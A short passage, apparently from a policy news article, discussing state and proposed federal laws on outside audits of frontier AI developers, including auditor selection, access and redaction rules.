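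This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but none of the state laws does that. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, with advice from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The argument is much weaker against rules on who chooses the auditor, how much access the auditor gets and what the developer may redact, because those rules don't depend on the science of testing. A legislature could write them now.

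Congress may replace some of these arrangements. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require outside audits nationally and override new state obligations on the same subjects. It had not advanced by September. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois and California laws but would prefer federal standards. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that federal standards could set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.
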